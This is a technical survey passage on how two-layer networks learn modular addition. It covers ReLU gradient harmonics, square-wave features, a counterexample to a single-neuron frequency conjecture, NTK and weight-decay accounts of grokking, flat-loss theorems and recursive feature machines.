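Most of the theorems on alignment, competition and coverage are about quadratic neurons, but most of the trained networks use ReLU. While the predictions are uniform, a quadratic neuron that starts at a single frequency stays there, but a ReLU neuron's gradient also adds harmonics, which are waves at multiples of that frequency.

### One gradient step with ReLU

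He et al. compute the gradient of a ReLU neuron on the full table, for uniform predictions and large p. The neuron has a shared input vector, and its weights are already pure waves, α cos(ωj + φ) on the input side and β cos(ωj + ψ) on the output side.

The gradient raises the output weight at j in proportion to the neuron's total activation over the pairs with answer j. Of the two halves of ReLU(s), s/2 and |s|/2, the first adds the same amount for every answer, so only |s| matters. The sum of two cosines is a product,

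$$\theta[x]+\theta[y]=2\alpha\cos\!\Big(\frac{\omega(x+y)}{2}+\varphi\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\Big)$$

and adding up its absolute value over the pairs with answer j gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi[j]}\approx\frac{2p\alpha}{\pi}\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{\omega j}{2}+\varphi\Big)\Big|-\text{constant}$$

This function's graph has k identical arches that meet at sharp corners. Its strongest non-constant Fourier component has frequency k and phase 2φ, so the phase doubles, as it does with a quadratic neuron. The corners add weaker harmonics at frequencies 2k, 3k and so on.

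For the input weight at j, the sum runs only over those x for which the neuron is active, and the result is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta[j]}\approx\frac{2p\beta}{\pi}\,\big|\sin(\omega j+\varphi)\big|\cos(\omega j+\psi-\varphi)$$

This push changes sign after half a period. Only odd multiples of k do that, so the even ones are missing. For an aligned neuron, the two formulas give these pushes relative to the one at frequency k:

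| Multiple of k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights | 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Input weights | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

He and colleagues summarise this in Proposition 6.3 as a push at r times k that falls off as 1/r². That is correct for large r, but the constants matter for small r. The input weights are pushed towards 3k at 60% of the main strength, whereas 1/r² alone would give one ninth.

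The proposition also restricts the wrong layer to odd multiples. It states the output weights receive only odd multiples, but the proof in the appendix derives all multiples for the output weights and only odd ones for the input weights. The experiment agrees with the proof. When He and colleagues started ReLU neurons at a single frequency k, small values appeared at 3k and 5k in the input weights and at 2k and 3k in the output weights.

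Multiples of a frequency wrap around modulo p. With p = 23 and a neuron at frequency 9, twice the frequency is 18, which counts as 5, and three times is 27, which counts as 4. For this p, the double of any frequency is also its 21-fold multiple, so a little weight can leak into the double. The distinction between odd and even multiples is therefore exact only in the limit of large p.

### Square waves in trained networks

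The push on an aligned neuron's input weights is zero at the peaks of the wave and largest halfway between a peak and a zero crossing. This raises the wave there towards the level of its peaks, so the tops flatten.

Flattened waves occur in trained networks. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained 256 ReLU neurons with separate input vectors on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. One frequency dominated in about 233 of the neurons, and their input weights looked like square waves, with intermediate values only near the sign changes.

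The clearest measurement is the share of a neuron's input weights that lie within 10% of its typical high or low value. A perfect square wave would score 100%, and a cosine about 30%. The ReLU networks averaged 68%. Networks with GELU, tanh and SiLU (another smooth relative of ReLU) scored between 38% and 43%. Quadratic networks scored 27% once inactive neurons were excluded, close to the cosine score. Swaroop also reports a significance test in favour of square waves, but the test shows only that periodic neurons fit a square wave relatively better than non-periodic ones do.

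A square wave contains only odd multiples of its frequency, with relative sizes of 1/3, 1/5 and so on. In the widest networks, the input weights had 0.22 at the third multiple and 0.07 at the fifth, and the other multiples lay between 0.04 and 0.06. The third multiple stands out, as expected if the gradient adds odd multiples to the input weights, but the fifth is barely above the background. The third is larger than the 1/9 of an inverse-square law and smaller than both the 1/3 of a square wave and the 0.60 of the initial push. The drop from the third to the fifth is roughly threefold, closer to the 2.8 of an inverse-square law than to the 1.7 of a square wave. This is weak support for an inverse-square law, because the proposition gives the push on a pure wave at one moment, not the sizes at the end of training. The initial push at the fifth multiple even has the wrong sign for a square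 wave, so the gradient must change as the wave flattens. Swaroop did not analyse the shape of the output weights, where the even multiples should appear.

Swaroop's own explanation is that square input waves work better with ReLU. To test this, Swaroop built networks for p = 97 directly from ideal waves with random phases. These are the accuracies with 128 neurons:

| Input and output waves | ReLU | Quadratic |
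|---|---|---|
| Cosine, cosine | 74.8% | 99.97% |
| Square, cosine | 79.7% | 98.6% |
| Square, square | 65.1% | 94.1% |

With square input waves of height 1, a ReLU neuron is active only if both summands fall in the positive half of their waves, and its activation is then always 2. Its average contribution to the correct answer's score is 2/π² = 0.20, compared with 4/(3π²) = 0.14 for cosines. The contributions also vary more, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves only from 0.28 to 0.30.

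That advantage is small, and a shape can be more accurate without training leading to it. The flattening push is a more direct explanation, but it leaves open why the 512 ReLU neurons that He and colleagues trained matched cosines almost exactly. Those neurons were trained with a shared input vector, on the full table and without weight decay. The modulus was also smaller, but Swaroop saw square waves at several moduli between 73 and 149. Neither paper isolates the cause of the difference.

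### Growth without a head start

The same formulas suggest why ReLU networks train more steadily than quadratic ones. If we keep only the push at the neuron's main frequency, with the loss summed over all pairs, they become

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=c\,\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=c\,\alpha\cos D,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=-c\Big(\frac{4\beta}{\alpha}+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big)\sin D$$

with c = 8p/(3π²). For a quadratic neuron, the relative growth rate increases with the size of the waves. Here it does not, so an aligned neuron grows exponentially, and a neuron that starts twice as large stays twice as large.

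If both waves start at the same size, they stay equal, and each doubling of their size divides the sine of the misalignment by 32. The next table compares how much neurons with different starts have grown by the time a perfectly aligned one has grown tenfold. The quadratic row repeats the earlier results for the output wave.

| Starting misalignment | 0° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 170° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
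| Quadratic | 10 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| ReLU | 10 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 3.8 |

At that point, all five ReLU neurons are within 0.02 degrees of alignment. This probably helps explain why all 512 neurons in the ReLU network ended up aligned. It also fits the view of He and colleagues that quadratic networks are unstable because well-aligned neurons get a head start.

These equations are rough because they ignore the harmonics, and a 60% push at 3k is not negligible. They do agree with the ReLU neuron that He and colleagues plotted, in which the phases aligned quickly and the two magnitudes grew together.

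Proposition 6.3 starts from a neuron that already has a single frequency, so it does not explain how a ReLU neuron with random weights comes to have one. In a quadratic neuron, the frequencies grow independently, and faster-than-exponential growth makes one of them dominate. But in a ReLU neuron, the frequencies interact from the start, and a pure wave at one frequency grows no faster than a pure wave at another.

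Swaroop's quadratic networks got 99.6% of the held-out pairs right, even though about 47% of their neurons ended with all input weights at practically zero. These neurons shrank only after the networks had first fitted their training data, and removing them did not change the accuracy. The ReLU networks had no such neurons. This difference would be expected if weight decay eliminates small quadratic neurons but has no size threshold for ReLU neurons.

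### Swapping the activation after training

A ReLU network's trained weights still work when ReLU is replaced with s², |s| or the exponential function, but not with s or s³. He and colleagues report that with s⁸, accuracy is still 100% but the loss rises to 0.05. With log(1 + e^{2s}), a smooth function resembling ReLU, the loss is 0.001. With s and s³, the losses are 4.2 and 3.9, worse than the 3.14 of a uniform guess.

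The activation s³ fails because it is odd, meaning that σ(−s) = −σ(s). Two neurons at the same frequency whose input phases differ by 180 degrees have input weights of opposite sign. Their output weights are identical, because the output phase is twice the input phase and doubling 180 degrees gives a full turn. With an odd activation, their contributions therefore cancel exactly. When the phases are evenly spread, every neuron has a nearly opposite partner, so the total contribution nearly vanishes. An even activation gives both neurons the same output, so their contributions add up.

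Tanh is also an odd function, but Swaroop's tanh networks reached 99.6% accuracy on held-out pairs. Their phases satisfied the usual rule only up to a shift of 180 degrees. This is probably because of the bias, a constant that these networks add to each neuron's input. The bias moves the neuron to a part of the tanh curve that bends upwards or downwards, and in the downward case the output wave must be inverted. When Swaroop replaced the trained weights with ideal waves and set the biases to zero, the tanh networks' accuracy fell to chance. Networks with ReLU, GELU, SiLU and quadratic activation stayed above 99% with square input waves and cosine output waves.

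### The question about a single neuron

ReLU neurons in wide networks seem to find single frequencies so reliably that one might expect a theorem that each neuron must do so. The simplest version of this question, about one neuron on its own, comes from the MAIS (Math for AI Safety) repository, a collection of open problems for mathematicians. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) presents the repository. According to Memana's references, the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the problem statement under Levine's direction, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another AI model, audited it.

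The neuron has separate input vectors u and v and an output vector w, and p is a prime of at least 5. Training is gradient flow on the cross-entropy averaged over the full table, without weight decay. The conjecture was that if the neuron is active on at least one pair at the start, then with probability one the direction of its weights converges and all the energy in the limit lies at one frequency. Energy means the total squared length of the three vectors after subtracting each vector's average. For p = 3 this would be trivially true, because there is only one frequency.

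Memana refutes the conjecture with a neuron that starts active on only one pair, 0 + 0, and has the wrong output weight for it. For positive numbers ε, A and B, with B larger than ε/2, the starting weights are:

| Residue | 0 | every other residue |
|---|---|---|
| u and v | ε/2 | −B |
| w | −A | 0 |

The neuron's input is ε for the pair (0, 0) and negative for every other pair. The neuron lowers the score of 0, which is the correct answer to 0 + 0. Gradient flow reduces the loss by correcting the output weight and lowering the neuron's activation at the same time. If the activation reaches zero before the output weight is corrected, the neuron is off for every pair, so it receives no gradient and never changes again.

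### Following the neuron until it stops

Let s be the neuron's input u[0] + v[0] for the active pair, and let g be the gap between the output weight of a wrong answer and that of the correct one. At the start, s = ε and g = A. By symmetry, the wrong answers keep equal weights. The probability of the correct answer is $\pi_0=1/(1+(p-1)e^{sg})$, and

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-\frac{2}{p^2}(1-\pi_0)\,g,\qquad \frac{dg}{dt}=-\frac{1}{p(p-1)}(1-\pi_0)\,s$$

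Both quantities shrink. Dividing one equation by the other removes the probability and the time, and it follows that

$$\Gamma=g^2-\frac{p}{2(p-1)}\,s^2$$

stays constant. If Γ is positive at the start, g can never fall below √Γ, so the output weight is still wrong when s reaches zero. That happens in finite time. While s and g are positive, the correct answer has a probability of at most 1/p, so s falls at a rate of at least 2(p − 1)√Γ/p³. The neuron therefore stops at a time

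$$T\le\frac{p^3\,\varepsilon}{2(p-1)\sqrt\Gamma}$$

No other pair can switch the neuron on before then, because u[0] and v[0] only decrease and the other input weights don't move.

At the end, u and v are 0 at residue 0 and −B everywhere else, and w also has one value at residue 0 and another everywhere else. Each vector is a constant plus a multiple of a spike at residue 0. A spike contains all frequencies in equal amounts, so each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies has 2/(p − 1) of the energy.

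The results below are for two moduli, with ε = A = B = 1. The actual stopping times come from integrating the equations numerically.

| Modulus p | 5 | 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Conserved quantity Γ | 0.375 | 0.477 |
| Final gap √Γ | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Upper bound on stopping time | 25.5 | 400 |
| Actual stopping time | 20 | 345 |
| Number of frequencies | 2 | 11 |
| Energy at each frequency | 50% | 9.1% |

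For p = 5, the final input vectors are (0, −1, −1, −1, −1), and the output vector is about (−0.69, −0.08, −0.08, −0.08, −0.08).

Random weights would never exactly equal these starting weights, but after any small enough change to them, the neuron still begins with one active pair, stops in finite time and ends with several frequencies. Gaussian starting weights fall in this region around the original start with positive probability, so random initialization can also lead to this failure.

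### Stronger versions

ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope is undefined. Memana's main proof sets the slope there to zero, the usual convention in software. An appendix that GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited shows that the result does not depend on this choice. From a suitable region of starting weights, the neuron stops for any slope between 0 and 1 at the kink.

The appendix also constructs a neuron that fails without switching off. It again starts active only on 0 + 0, but its output weight favours the correct answer, so its input for this pair grows. As u[0] rises, the pairs (0, j) come close to activating the neuron. If they did, they would raise the score of 0, which is the wrong answer for these pairs, so the gradient pushes v[j] down exactly as fast as u[0] rises. The same happens with the pairs (j, 0). The neuron therefore stays active on a single pair forever, while its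 weights grow without limit.

It has memorised one entry of the table. The loss on that entry goes to zero, while the loss on each other entry stays at log p. For p = 5, the average loss falls only from 1.61, the loss of a uniform guess, to 1.55. The direction of the weights converges, and each frequency again holds 2/(p − 1) of the energy.

A further theorem replaces ReLU with smooth activation functions that are exactly zero for negative inputs and equal to ReLU above a small positive value. The neuron's activation then approaches zero without reaching it, but the weights still converge to a mixture of frequencies. Another theorem replaces gradient flow with gradient descent on the full table, using any fixed step size. If ε is small enough, the first step makes the neuron's input negative and training ends. With p = 5, A = 1 and a step size of 0.1, any ε below 0.0064 is small enough.

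### How far the counterexample reaches

The conjecture was that failure has probability zero, so a single region of bad starts refutes it, however small. The regions in these proofs are small for larger p because they all require exactly one active pair. The p pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on share no weights, so with Gaussian starting weights each is active independently with probability one half. At most one of them can be active in these regions, so a neuron starts there with probability at most (p + 1)/2^p. This bound is 19% for p = 5, but only about 3 in a million for p = 23. Neurons that start with many active pairs may also stop or memorise, but Memana does not estimate how often.

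The conjecture also required exactly 100% of the energy to lie at one frequency, which was doubtful even for neurons that stay active on many pairs. While the predictions are uniform, the ReLU gradient pushes a pure wave towards its harmonics. The trained neurons that Swaroop measured would also fail this requirement, since a third harmonic 0.22 times the size of the main wave has about 5% of its energy. A claim that most of the energy ends up at one frequency, with high probability, would be closer to the experimental results, and these counterexamples do not settle it for large p.

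They also do not affect the theorem that quadratic neurons on a sphere converge to a single frequency, because a quadratic activation is not flat on any range of inputs. For wide ReLU networks, they show only that an argument about each neuron separately cannot cover every initialization. Such networks can tolerate some neurons failing to settle on one frequency. In Swaroop's runs, about 23 of the 256 ReLU neurons had no dominant frequency, and silencing them changed the accuracy by only 0.0004.

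Both ways of failing rely on the activation being exactly zero over a range of inputs. Softplus, log(1 + e^s), is positive everywhere, so a softplus neuron never loses its gradient completely, and the question is still open for such activations. The theorems also don't cover momentum, Adam or training on small batches. Memana expects a similar counterexample for the permutations of three objects, and points to a follow-up problem in the MAIS repository, which is to describe quantitatively where a single ReLU neuron ends up.

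## Feature learning after the training data are memorised

When a network groks, its features keep changing between memorisation and generalisation, although the training pairs are already right.

### Three phases in a run with p = 23

He and colleagues trained their ReLU network for p = 23 on a random 75% of the pairs, about 397 of 529, using AdamW with a weight decay of 2.0. They tracked the loss, the accuracy, the size of the weights and two measures of the features. The first measure is the average of |sin D| over the neurons, taken at each neuron's strongest frequency. It is about 0.64 for random phases and 0 for aligned ones. The second is the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of a weight vector's Fourier coefficients divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It rises as fewer coefficients dominate. For p = 23, it is about 0.12 for random weights and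 between 0.5 and 1 for a pure wave, depending on the wave's phase, because the sine and cosine coefficients count separately.

They divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Size of the weights | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 2,200 | grows quickly | accuracy reaches about 70% |
| Fast clean-up | 2,200 to about 10,000 | keeps growing | loss falls sharply |
| Slow clean-up | after about 10,000 | shrinks | accuracy creeps towards 100% |

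The network reached 70% accuracy on held-out pairs in the first phase by memorising the same pairs in swapped order, not by real generalisation. The two summands share one input vector, so swapping them leaves the input unchanged. With 75% of the table used for training, the training set should contain the swapped version of 72% of the held-out pairs. The network got all the others wrong.

The network memorised the training data in two stages. By about step 1,000, it had learned the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, which count twice in the loss. Its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero by then, and it learned them later. Held-out accuracy also fell at first, from 5% to zero. This is consistent with that order, because a held-out pair is either the mirror image of a training pair that counts once or has no mirror image in the training set.

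By step 2,200, the neurons that He and colleagues plotted already had a dominant frequency, with noise at the other frequencies, and the phases were roughly aligned. The hidden layer therefore did not stay random while the network memorised, whereas it does in the first stage of Tian's framework.

He and colleagues attribute the two later phases to weight decay, which they say prunes the stray frequencies. This is an interpretation of the curves. They prove no theorem about the run and do not report switching off weight decay after memorisation to see whether the stray frequencies persist.

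Weight decay also cannot prune the frequencies alone, because it shrinks them all at the same relative rate. The gradient must counteract decay for the dominant frequency but not for the others. Decay would then shrink the others at about the right speed. With a learning rate of 0.0001, decay removes 0.02% of each weight per step, so a frequency that the gradient does not reinforce shrinks to 21% of its size over the 7,800 steps of the second phase.

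### The error that weight decay leaves

Such a gradient requires some remaining error, even though the network already gets every training pair right. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues attribute this error to weight decay, which prevents the network from matching its targets exactly. Tian's gradient formula for the hidden layer also depends on this error but treats the hidden activations as fixed, whereas Pracher and colleagues analyse the whole network using its neural tangent kernel (NTK).

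Their loss, like Tian's, can be written as half the summed squared error plus a weight-decay term of strength λ. Let f be the list of all outputs on the training pairs, y the list of targets and r = y − f the errors. The matrix J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights Θ, and the NTK is $K=JJ^\top$. Under gradient flow the weights change at the rate $J^\top r-\lambda\Theta$, so the outputs change at the rate $Kr-\lambda J\Theta$.

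In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights quadruples every output. For functions of this kind, Euler's identity gives JΘ = 2f. Replacing f by y − r leads to

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-(K+2\lambda I)\,r+2\lambda y$$

Now suppose that K stays constant. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue Λ, the error then settles at a fixed fraction of the target:

$$\frac{r}{y}=\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda}$$

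This is Theorem 1 for a two-layer network. For other networks of this type, k replaces the 2, where multiplying all weights by a positive number c multiplies the outputs by c^k.

| Eigenvalue Λ | 198λ | 18λ | 2λ | 0.5λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the target left as error | 1% | 10% | 50% | 80% |

Many experiments average the loss, which makes decay with the same coefficient stronger relative to the loss. In one run modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,376 pairs and 97 outputs and set the decay to 0.000025. This corresponds to λ = 2.88 in the equation above, so the remaining error in a direction with an eigenvalue of 52 is 10% of the target in that direction.

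The formula is least accurate for weak directions, where the error is largest. Decay shrinks K at the relative rate 2λ, while the error settles at the rate Λ + 2λ. The error therefore settles a hundred times faster than K shrinks when Λ = 198λ, but only twice as fast when Λ = 2λ. For weak directions, the theorem is better used to conclude that much of the error remains than to calculate its exact size.

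### Two equations for one Fourier direction

The remaining error also changes K. Pracher and colleagues take the equation for this change from the neural tangent hierarchy, a series of equations for how the NTK evolves. It contains a term proportional to the errors and a decay term, −2λK. They then follow a single Fourier direction, a pattern of outputs that forms a wave in the sum of the summands. Let Λ now be the strength of the NTK in this direction, and let r and y be the components of the error and the target along it. The simplified equations are

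$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-(\Lambda+2\lambda)\,r+2\lambda y,\qquad \frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=a\,r-2\lambda\Lambda$$

The coupling a measures how much correcting the output along this direction also strengthens the NTK there. If a is positive, the remaining error makes the network more responsive in that direction.

Theorem 2 states that for constant positive a, the equations have exactly one equilibrium with Λ ≥ 0, and that it is stable:

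$$\Lambda_*=\sqrt{\lambda^2+ay}-\lambda,\qquad r_*=\frac{2\lambda}{a}\Lambda_*$$

A direction that does not occur in the target has y = 0 and therefore dies out.

To get the delay, Pracher and colleagues assume that the error adjusts quickly to the current value of Λ. It is then 2λy/(Λ + 2λ), and

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=2\lambda\Big(\frac{ay}{\Lambda+2\lambda}-\Lambda\Big)$$

For weak decay, the bracket hardly depends on λ, so the speed is proportional to λ. Each update advances time by η, so the number of updates needed is proportional to 1/(ηλ). Held-out accuracy can still rise abruptly, because a prediction becomes correct only when the correct answer's score exceeds the highest score among the wrong answers. If many pairs reach this point at similar values of Λ, their predictions become correct at almost the same time.

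Strong weight decay lowers the equilibrium value of Λ. If this value is below the one needed for generalisation, the network does not generalise. This limit applies after memorisation, unlike the threshold on initial weights that Wang and colleagues derived for the early phase.

The two equations rest on the assumptions that the Fourier direction is nearly an eigenvector of K, that most of the error lies along it, and that other directions barely affect it. They also require the coupling to be positive and to change slowly. The symmetry of addition makes the Fourier direction a natural choice, but nobody has derived the other conditions from random starting weights. Pracher and colleagues state that the sign of a does not follow from the form of the network.

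The coupling also cannot have been constant since the start of training. Without decay, the two equations keep Λ²/2 + ar constant. If the outputs start near zero, r falls from y to zero during the initial fit, and Λ rises to at least √(2ay). This is above the equilibrium value, which is at most √(ay), so Λ would fall after memorisation instead of growing. Λ can grow after memorisation only if the coupling was weaker during the fit or the network fitted the data along other directions. Pracher and colleagues assume a constant coupling only after the fit, which avoids the contradiction but leaves the low starting value of Λ unexplained.

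### Kernel measurements and two grids of runs

In the run modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues condensed the NTK into a 97 × 97 table of similarities between answers. A periodic pattern in this table sharpened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, mostly after the network had fitted its training pairs. They rescaled the table to remove changes in its overall size, so the measurement shows that the pattern became more periodic but not whether Λ grew.

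They also changed the features directly. They trained 40 pairs of networks, with the same initialisation and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 updates, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its table towards that of an already trained network. Both then continued under the same loss. The penalised networks reached 50% held-out accuracy after 13,500 updates on average, and the others after 20,200. Early features therefore affect the length of the delay. But the experiment does not test the equations for a single frequency, because the penalty acted on many at once.

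The largest experiments varied the learning rate and weight decay on a grid. All runs used p = 23 and the same 368 of the 529 pairs.

| | Two-layer ReLU network | One-block transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates × decays | 84 × 90 | 42 × 45 |
| Runs | 7,560 | 1,890 |
| Updates per run | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| ηλ × updates at the fitted boundary | 2.6 | 1.0 |

At weak decay, the boundary between memorising and generalising runs followed η ∝ 1/λ fairly closely in both grids. In terms of training time (last row), a two-layer network generalised by the end of its run if ηλ times the number of updates exceeded about 2.6. The transformer followed the same rule with a smaller constant, although it does not meet the theory's requirement that doubling the weights multiplies the outputs by a fixed factor.

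All runs in a grid also shared one random start, so the grids show how the outcome depends on η and λ but not how much it varies between starts. The full curve for the two-layer network, which bends upwards at strong decay, is weaker evidence than it looks because Pracher and colleagues inferred the starting strength, the required strength and the product ay from the boundary itself. In their fit, Λ has to rise by only 0.03% to turn a memorising network into a generalising one, and an extra factor of 25 slows the process to the observed speed. They acknowledge that the fit does not determine how much the NTK grows.

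### The same delay without feature learning

A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) can occur without feature learning. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that ridge regression with fixed features can fit its training data early, generalise badly for an arbitrarily long time, and eventually generalise well.

Their model predicts with the inner product of a trained weight vector and a fixed list of m features. If there are fewer training examples than features, part of the weight vector is perpendicular to the feature vectors of all the training examples. This part has no effect on the training predictions but adds noise to the held-out ones. Only weight decay shrinks it, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each update.

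With 100 examples, 1,000 random features, a learning rate of 1 and a decay of 0.0001, the bound implies that the held-out error stays above 0.01 for about the first 12,000 updates. Halving the decay doubles this number.

Fixed features do not always produce grokking. *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026) reports that adding more of some structured features lowered held-out accuracy from 100% to near chance, with no delayed rise. The theorem by Xu and colleagues, which is not about modular addition, also requires a target that the features can represent and enough examples relative to the size of the weights that represent it.

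Pracher and colleagues accept that the timing alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. They reply that their theory also predicts changes in the NTK after memorisation, and they cite the measured kernel and the temporary penalty as evidence. This answer is reasonable for the runs modulo 97 but weaker for the grids, where they measured only outcomes and times. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that fixed features need a constant fraction of the addition table, but that result does not rule out fixed features when 70% of the table is available.

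Xu and colleagues list as an open problem a full proof that grokking occurs through a change from fixed to learned features. Pracher and colleagues offer a quantitative mechanism for this change, but they make assumptions about the coupling and the Fourier direction that a full proof would have to derive.

### Two theorems at a nearly constant loss

With the cross-entropy loss, a network can classify every training pair correctly at almost any loss below log p. For example, if p = 101 and the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by 0.02, accuracy is 100%, but the loss is 4.595, against 4.615 for a uniform guess. A flat loss is therefore weak evidence that the features have stopped changing. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) proved in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that features and held-out accuracy can improve while the loss barely changes.

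They measure the features by the Fourier share, which they call the Fourier fraction: the share of the hidden activations' variation over the whole table that depends only on x + y. A perfect network of single-frequency quadratic neurons scores only 0.4, because squaring a sum of two waves also produces waves in x − y, 2x and 2y. They also fit a separate output layer to the hidden activations at various times, using only the training pairs, to test whether the features would already support correct held-out answers.

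They use an unusual optimiser that updates the hidden layer with Muon's step UVᵀ, without momentum and rescaled to length 1, and the output layer with its gradient divided by the gradient's length. Apart from decay, each layer moves a fixed distance per update however small its gradient is, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. The theorems cover two-layer ReLU networks with separate input vectors and weight decay only on the hidden layer.

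| | Theorem 4.1 | Theorem 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | any prime from 101 | any prime above an unspecified size |
| Training pairs | those whose difference y − x is a nonzero square modulo p | each pair with probability 4/5 |
| Number of neurons | at least p(p² + 3)/2 | p²(p − 1)² |
| Training accuracy | 100% throughout | 100% throughout |
| Training loss | less than 0.0201 below log p | within 5% of a chosen level, which can be as low as one likes |
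| Held-out accuracy | 0% at some early updates, 100% at some later ones | 0% at the start, close to 100% at the last update |
| Gain in Fourier share | more than 0.0998 | more than 1/(24J(3p + 1)) at each of J updates |

In Theorem 4.1, the loss varies by less than 0.45% in total. Theorem 4.2 allows it to vary by up to 10% and holds with probability at least 1 − 2/√p over the choice of training pairs. It also guarantees that the refit is accurate from the first update, long before the network itself is.

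Both theorems start from specially constructed weights. For Theorem 4.1, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan build a core of neurons that already adds correctly, but by a small margin. They add some neurons that push the network towards wrong answers on held-out pairs only, and others that lower the Fourier share without affecting any answer. Decay shrinks both groups of added neurons while the core keeps the answers on training pairs correct. Held-out accuracy jumps when the core's effect on the output exceeds that of the neurons favouring wrong answers.

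In this case, weight decay provably removes unwanted parts of a solution, as He and colleagues suggest it does in their run. But the arithmetic is present from the start, so the theorem does not explain how the core could form.

Theorem 4.2 uses a more natural training set and allows a low loss, but it guarantees only a tiny change in the features. The bounds on the gain over all J updates sum to 1/(24(3p + 1)), about 0.00001 for p near 1,000. The initial features can already represent every function on the table, so the refit improves because ridge regression selects a better combination of them.

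The theorems also hold for small changes to the constructed weights, so they cover open regions of starting points. Nobody has proved that training from ordinary random weights enters these regions. The networks in the theorems are also much wider than those in experiments. Theorem 4.1 needs 515,302 neurons for p = 101.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tried the training pairs of Theorem 4.1 with p = 101, similar update settings and only 512 neurons, starting from random weights. The loss stayed near log p, and the refit eventually reached 100% held-out accuracy. But after 40,000 updates the network still got a few training pairs wrong, and its held-out accuracy was only 25% to 47%.

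### Twenty runs from random weights

A different set-up came closer to the theorems' conclusions. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons on 80% of the table for p = 31, with a large starting scale for the hidden layer and weight decay on both layers. They used earlier runs to choose the settings and a window from update 4,500 to 12,000, then trained 20 networks with fresh starting weights and training pairs.

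In all 20 runs, training accuracy was 100% throughout the window and the loss stayed near 1.5, varying by 6% to 8%. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. The refit reached 90% at update 6,500, and the networks themselves reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

The loss stays high because weight decay limits the size of the output layer's weights. Each update adds a step of length η and removes a fraction ηλ of the existing weights, so their norm cannot stay above 1/λ. With a decay of 0.2 on this layer, the limit is 5, which all the networks had nearly reached by the start of the window.

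The Fourier share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, but mostly because other activity shrank. The part of the activations that depends on x + y grew by 22–31%, while the total variation fell to about a fifth of its earlier value. This resembles the construction in Theorem 4.1, although here the useful part also grew somewhat.

The loss also fell slightly during the recovery, by 1.5% to 3.4% as held-out accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. In a preregistered test with p = 23, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan required that the loss not fall by more than a small tolerance before held-out accuracy reached 90%. Only 10 of 20 runs passed, short of the required 18. All 20 new runs passed a second test, which followed the recovery only to 50% accuracy.

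The optimiser matters for this effect. Deeper networks still generalised when an ordinary gradient step of fixed length replaced the Muon-like step, but the loss kept falling during the recovery. A one-block transformer needed a slowly shrinking factor on its scores to keep the loss from falling.

### Kernel machines that learn the same structure

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, obtained a delayed rise in held-out accuracy with no neural network and no gradient descent. They used a kernel machine, which predicts from a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. The similarity of inputs s and s′, each made of two one-hot vectors joined together, is

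$$k(s,s')=(s^\top M s')^2$$

At first, M is the identity matrix, and the similarity between two pairs depends only on how many summands they share in the same position. It is 4 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share one summand and 0 otherwise, so 17 + 9 and 16 + 10 have similarity 0 even though they have the same answer.

A recursive feature machine improves M by repeating three steps:

1. It solves a system of linear equations for the weights that fit every training pair exactly.
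2. At each training input, it computes the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input coordinates. It multiplies the resulting matrix by its transpose and averages over the training inputs. The result, G, is the average gradient outer product, which is large for input directions to which the outputs are sensitive.
3. It replaces M with the square root of G.

The derivatives here describe the fitted function and are not used to update weights by gradient descent. The training loss is zero in every round. For p = 61, held-out accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose quickly to 100%. Meanwhile, M changed steadily. The block of M that links the two summands developed stripes, with nearly equal entries along diagonals that wrap around the edges.

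A matrix with constant wrapped diagonals is called circulant. It is a weighted sum of the shift matrices from the derivation by Wang and colleagues, so its eigenvectors are the same Fourier waves. (For some operations the stripes run along the other diagonals, which amounts to reversing the order of one summand.)

Mallinar and colleagues found similar stripes in quadratic networks trained on half of the table. They multiplied the transpose of the input weight matrix by the matrix, which gives a 2p × 2p matrix comparable to M. For addition, its correlation with the square root of the network's own G was 0.955. Single-frequency neurons produce such stripes because of the same cosine identity that lets them add.

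The match concerns only these matrices, since a kernel machine has no neurons that could settle on one frequency or align their phases. A random circulant matrix, which contains all frequencies, was also enough for an ordinary kernel machine to generalise without learning any features. Trained on 17.5% of the table, networks whose inputs had passed through such a matrix reached 100% held-out accuracy within several hundred epochs, while ordinary networks had not reached it after 3,000.

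Their Theorem 5.1 shows that a quadratic kernel with suitable circulant matrices performs modular subtraction by multiplying Fourier coefficients, and the same argument works for addition. The theorem assumes the full table and a separate, hand-built matrix for each answer. It does not prove that the three repeated steps find these matrices.

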